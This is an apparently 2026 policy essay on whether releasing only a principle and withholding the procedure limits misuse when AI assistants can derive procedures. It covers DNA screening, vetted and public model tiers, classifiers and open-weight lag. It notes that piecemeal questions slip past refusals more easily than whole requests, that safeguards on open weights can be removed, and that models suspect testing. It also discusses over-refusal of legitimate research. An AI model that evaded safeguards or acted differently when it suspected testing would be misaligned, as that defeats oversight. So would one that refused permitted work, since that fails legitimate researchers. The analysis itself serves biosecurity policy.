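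People did all the physical work in those rounds. In a separate test, a robot that takes instructions in plain English carried out both the standard method and one of GPT-5's early improvements. Its relative improvement was close to the scientists' (2.13-fold against 2.39-fold), but with either method it produced only about a tenth as many cell colonies. OpenAI suspects the shortfall came from the robot's liquid handling, temperature control and the finer points of handling cells. Because the robot and the scientists followed the same procedure, the tenfold gap is a crude measure of how much physical skill mattered in this task. But a good enough method can still give a usable result when it is carried out less skillfully.

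Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported a larger experiment in which robots did most of the bench work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reactions, a program rejected any that the robots couldn't run, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best previous result.

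The GPT-5-driven lab was less independent than its technical paper suggests. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* states that the system handled the design, the experiments, the analysis and the new hypotheses. But OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that people handled the chemicals and supervised improvements to the protocol, and that the work still involved practical details for experienced operators. The system worked on only one protein. Many of the record-breaking mixtures came immediately after the team gave GPT-5 a computer for analysing data and a web browser for finding relevant papers, which would be less useful for a discovery with no literature.

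These laboratories raise e, because a machine can replace some of the user's bench skill. They probably also raise d, at least for work where a single test takes hours or a day or two, because a laboratory that runs thousands of reactions and returns the results supplies some of the feedback that assistants get easily in software. Such laboratories would therefore reduce what a publisher gains by withholding a procedure, although their staff can refuse a customer.

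### Screening orders for DNA

Materials are the other practical barrier, and governments can control them more easily than they can control skill. For nuclear weapons, the main control is on plutonium and enriched uranium. In biology, much of the recent effort has gone into controlling synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for laboratories.

In nucleic acid screening, a supplier checks who the customer is and compares each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and its use was voluntary.

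The American government added a condition on research funding in April 2024. Researchers with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page. An executive order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced, and the White House issued the new version on 5 November 2026.

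*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

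The policy works through federal funding, so a rule for all buyers would need legislation. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending when NTI published its article on 12 November 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and sent to committee. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to conduct screening, with audits and adversarial tests.

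A law requiring nucleic acid synthesis screening has unusually wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter in favour of it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins also suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

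### What these barriers do for principle-only release

Controls on materials lower e both for people who got the procedure from an answerer and for people who derived it with an assistant, because a supplier can refuse an order from either. This leaves the withholding ratio unchanged. In the earlier example with a good assistant, withholding the procedure prevented 20 successes among a thousand people. If better controls stopped nine attempts in ten, withholding it would prevent only 2. Better controls therefore make everyone much safer, but they also make principle-only release matter less. A shortage of bench skill has the same effect.

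This assumes that both kinds of customer need the materials equally often. Somebody with a finished procedure might need one order, while somebody deriving it by trial and error might need ten. If screening had an independent 20% chance of stopping each order (an invented figure), the first person would get their order 80% of the time, and the second would get all ten about 11% of the time. Real orders from one customer are not independent, and an assistant may reduce the number of failed attempts. But where derivation requires repeated experiments with controlled materials, screening makes withholding the procedure more useful by lowering d.

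The other exception is a procedure that includes tacit knowledge. An ordinary protocol lists the steps, but a superintelligent answerer could also explain how to recognize a failing step, which measurements can safely be imprecise, and how to adapt the work to poor equipment. Like the heat pump without brazed joints, such a procedure would be easier to carry out than an assistant's version, so withholding it would still restrict people.

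How much a principles-only release would restrict people depends on the kind of know-how they need. An AI assistant could write down weak tacit knowledge, perhaps better than experts can, and replace some of the advice people get from colleagues. It couldn't convey bodily skill in writing, but it could design procedures that require less of it. A publisher wanting to withhold only a little should therefore probably start with troubleshooting advice and simplified methods. An assistant can often work out a plausible list of steps, but in a new field it would have no experienced people to learn from until legitimate laboratories had made the same mistakes its users would make and written about them.

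## Who can use which assistants, and for how long the restriction lasts

Withholding a procedure can still restrict people who don't have access to an assistant that can derive it. The argument against releasing only principles assumes that the people who would misuse a procedure can use such an assistant. In late 2026, whether they can depends on the model. Companies offer some models only to vetted customers and others to the public with safeguards, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it unsupervised.

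The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases for weapons engineering. This shows that a violent group can get access to ordinary public assistants, but it gives little indication of how good the engineering was.

### What developers keep from the public

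Anthropic offers the same underlying model to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2 and to everyone else as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research tasks. Blocked security requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, both of which are less capable.

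OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says that OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, and offers it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for work such as developing exploits. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, companies must prove who they are and let OpenAI assess their security and intended use of the model, while individual researchers can join only by invitation and need an identity check, a legal declaration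 and a physical security key.

However, the vetted models are not much more capable than the public ones. On a test of exploiting known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48% and Astra 42%. On another test, Astra solved 96 of 288 challenges and GPT-6 Cyber solved 90. These are OpenAI's own figures. Fable and Mythos are the same model apart from the safeguards. So the public models already have most of the ability, and the restriction holds only if their safeguards work.

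Both companies have widened access since October. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more companies in the United States and abroad can now use Mythos. In June the US government had restricted access to both models. It lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added classifiers, but Mythos became available again only to a smaller group of users. OpenAI plans to open GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

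Much of the pressure to widen access comes from people with legitimate uses. Many security professionals have had their requests refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and Hindustan Times reports that an August update cut those false blocks by about 85%. The vetted groups will probably keep growing for the same reason. Thousands of security professionals already take part in Daybreak, and a single careless or dishonest member could let an outsider in.

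### Why refusals protect a whole procedure better than its parts

Suppose a company decided that its assistant must never help anyone build a heat pump. The assistant could easily recognise and refuse a request for complete build instructions. But deriving those instructions involves working out how much air a fan must move, when a cold coil will frost over and how long to run a vacuum pump. People who ventilate offices or repair freezers ask the same questions, so an assistant that refused to answer them would be useless to many customers.

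In most engineering, a finished procedure makes its purpose clear, but many of its parts have harmless uses and don't look suspicious on their own. Refusals by AI assistants are therefore a better defence against someone who asks for the whole procedure than against someone who already has the principle and only needs help with the engineering. Releasing only the principle puts more people in the second position.

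A really new principle might make this worse. Developers build safeguards around hazards they know about, so their classifiers would not be designed to catch the dangers of an answerer's latest discovery. This is an inference, since no such discovery exists, but it suggests that a publisher would have to warn AI companies before publishing, and that the warning would itself draw attention to the dangerous use.

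Developers are trying to judge requests by their context. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol where the risk of harm "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". This is the right thing to improve, but a model can only use the context it has, and a biologist and an attacker may provide very similar context.

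Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in its threat assessment that it found intent hard to determine. It took the cases as evidence of serious research linked to state actors "who routinely evade our access controls", and concluded that a developer has to check accounts and institutions as well as requests.

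We can't tell from the five cases Anthropic disrupted how many it missed. But releasing only principles mainly restricts unskilled individuals, and the public evidence about them is old. In the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with the safeguards of mid-2025, though the measure is rather doubtful. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for the much stricter safeguards of late 2026.

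### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these models restrict people only by being less capable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this difference for security work in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

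AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It also applies this range to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which slightly understates that model's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even when it was new.

Other estimates are fairly similar. Using a capability index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its newer estimates for particular skills.

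| What the tests measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Short security tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Attack on a simulated network (GLM-5.2) | nearly 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Security benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

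Deriving a procedure is more like attacking a network than like a short task, because it takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil later ones. So seven months may be a better guide than four, but AISI treats its network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

### Turning the gap into a delay

For someone who can use only open-weight models, the wait for a working result is roughly

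wait = capability gap + time to derive the procedure + time to carry it out

Suppose the answerer's principle is published on 1 January 2027, the same day that a restricted model first becomes able to derive the procedure from it. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one that can derive the procedure will appear between May and August. Suppose also that the derivation takes a week and carrying out the procedure takes three months (both figures are invented). Our reader, who has to wait for the open-weight model, would then finish the procedure between early August and early November.

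If the answerer had also published the procedure, the same reader would have finished at the start of April. The three months of practical work are needed either way, so they add to the time before any harm but not to the delay from withholding the procedure. Withholding it delayed the reader by the capability gap plus the week, which comes to between four and a little over seven months.

The withholding ratio for this reader depends heavily on the deadline. For any deadline between early April and the end of July, he can succeed with the procedure but has no chance with only the principle, so the ratio is infinite. For a deadline at the end of the year, the ratio is 1/d for the open-weight model, which might not be far above 1.

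Other readers face different delays, and the publisher has to worry about the shortest. A vetted customer with bad intentions doesn't have to wait, and neither does anyone who gets a public model to help despite its safeguards. Someone who insists on running the model on a home computer may wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware take up to a year to match the best ones.

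### When the calculation goes wrong

AISI warns that its security results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. This limitation is serious because none of these estimates covers planning laboratory work. Open-weight models might be further behind in biology, where useful data is harder to get, or they might be closer.

The calculation also uses a past gap as a forecast. When testers say that GLM-5.2 is four months behind, they mean that it matches a closed model from four months ago, not that it will match today's best model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this distinction with a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

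The two meanings give the same answer as long as progress is steady, but closed models sometimes jump ahead of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was around 7 months ahead in security. If open-weight models follow the trend 6 or 7 months late, they would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after it appeared, in about May or June 2027. AISI says that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a jump. Open-weight models might catch up sooner, since some developers train their models on the output of closed ones.

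The average gap also gives no delay when a model that is months behind overall is already good enough to work out a particular procedure. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had already turned unreleased Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at security work than the strongest closed American models, but a weaker model can still be enough for an attack.

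If no model can yet derive the procedure, the restriction lasts until one can, and then for the length of the gap. Counting the gap from today would underestimate how long the restriction lasts. Biology may be in this position for some tasks. In Anthropic's protocol trial, everything written with Mythos Preview contained fatal errors. Withholding the procedure for such a task has an effect now and will continue to for an unknown time, probably longer than seven months.

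### What experts expected from safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on how much safeguards and controls on materials would reduce the danger. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

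So the experts thought that the two measures together would remove nearly all the added risk. But only screening would work against someone with an open-weight model, and it wouldn't stop them from deriving the procedure. The forecast supports using several barriers at once, but it includes no estimate of the effect of withholding procedures.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030, but further testing for the same study suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. If their conditional estimate was right, the risk without better safeguards should have been about 1.5% a year from then on. Yet the institute's 2026 panel, mentioned in connection with the Active Site trial, put the chance of a very large outbreak caused by people at 0.2 to 0.3% for 2028. The panels and questions differed, so the estimates don't necessarily contradict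 each other. But forecasters now seem less worried by a good score on a written test than they had expected to be.

National-security experts seem more worried, though that may be because they were asked a vaguer question. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states.

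### Testing a principle before publishing it

A publisher could try to find out how long a principle would stay safe to publish. The following measures are inferences, since nobody seems to have proposed them for an answerer, but each adapts something that AI companies or governments already do with models.

The most obvious measure is to test the principle before publishing it. The releaser would give it to the best available assistants, with safeguards switched off and expert users to help, and see whether they could derive a working procedure. If they could, withholding the procedure would be nearly useless, and the releaser would have to decide whether to publish the principle at all. AI companies already let outsiders test models in a similar way. For example, AISI and two other organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

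A pass would expire, however, and the publisher couldn't take the principle back. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found that the length of security task AI can manage, measured in human working time, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 10.5 hours. If a derivation would take a human expert 100 hours (an invented figure), closed models would need 3.25 more doublings, or about 18 months at that rate. The study put open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones, so the pass would expire for everyone roughly two years after February 2026.

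This estimate could easily be wrong. With a smaller computing budget, the same model reached only 3.1 hours, so a tester using that budget would have expected the pass to last ten months longer. The figures also come from security, and nobody knows whether they hold for chemistry. A sensible publisher would at least test with as much computing power as an attacker could obtain, and then assume the result was too optimistic.

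A pass might also be wrong on the day of the test. If the assistants fail in all of 100 independent attempts, their true success rate could still be about 3%, which is too high if thousands of people will read the principle. The test also assumes that an assistant tries as hard when tested as it does in use, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested.

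Judging the attempts would be harder still. Nobody can safely check a weapon procedure by carrying it out, so the releaser would have to rely on expert graders, as the desk trials did. A successful test would also produce the very document the policy was meant to prevent, and somebody could then steal it.

### Delaying publication

Delaying publication of the principle instead is a poor idea on its own. Assistants will be better at working out the procedures in 2028 than in 2027, so publishing in 2028 will probably mean a lower withholding ratio on the day of publication. Other scientists may also discover the principle in the meantime, and everyone who would have benefited from it has to wait.

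The delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare a defence. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed systems. The preparation is fairly clear in software, where defenders can look for flaws and fix them. However, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue, the less powerful tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

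Biology has lacked an equivalent, and Britain is trying to build one. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use the best AI models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the official announcement, republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing and model credits. Both companies will also give it trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind will seek to do the same.

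A laboratory like this could be a natural place to send a dangerous principle before publication, although the announcement doesn't suggest it. But the laboratory is new and has no results yet, and seven months is a short time to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. A defence that takes three years to prepare needs a three-year delay, and the gap between models is shorter than that.

### Telling only vetted people

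The remaining option is to give the principle only to people who have passed a check, as companies do with Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber. This would work even if assistants could derive any procedure from its principle, because an attacker who had never heard of the principle couldn't ask an assistant to work from it. But this is no longer principle-only release, since the protection comes from hiding the principle. And if the vetted people are trustworthy, the releaser may as well give them the procedure too and save them the work of deriving it.

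A principle is also much harder to control than a model. OpenAI can monitor how customers use GPT-6 Cyber and close an account, because the model stays on OpenAI's computers. A principle may be only one sentence long, and a vetted scientist who has read it can't be made to forget it. She also can't easily avoid revealing it through what she works on next, and her published results might be enough for a good assistant to work out the rest.

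Vetting would also exclude most of the people who could put the principle to good use, including some whose countries or employers aren't on any approved list. AI companies have loosened their restrictions because of similar complaints, and a publisher of important scientific discoveries would receive many more. Smyth's report on the atomic bomb went on public sale within weeks of Hiroshima, but at that time nobody could ask a machine to fill in what the report had left out.
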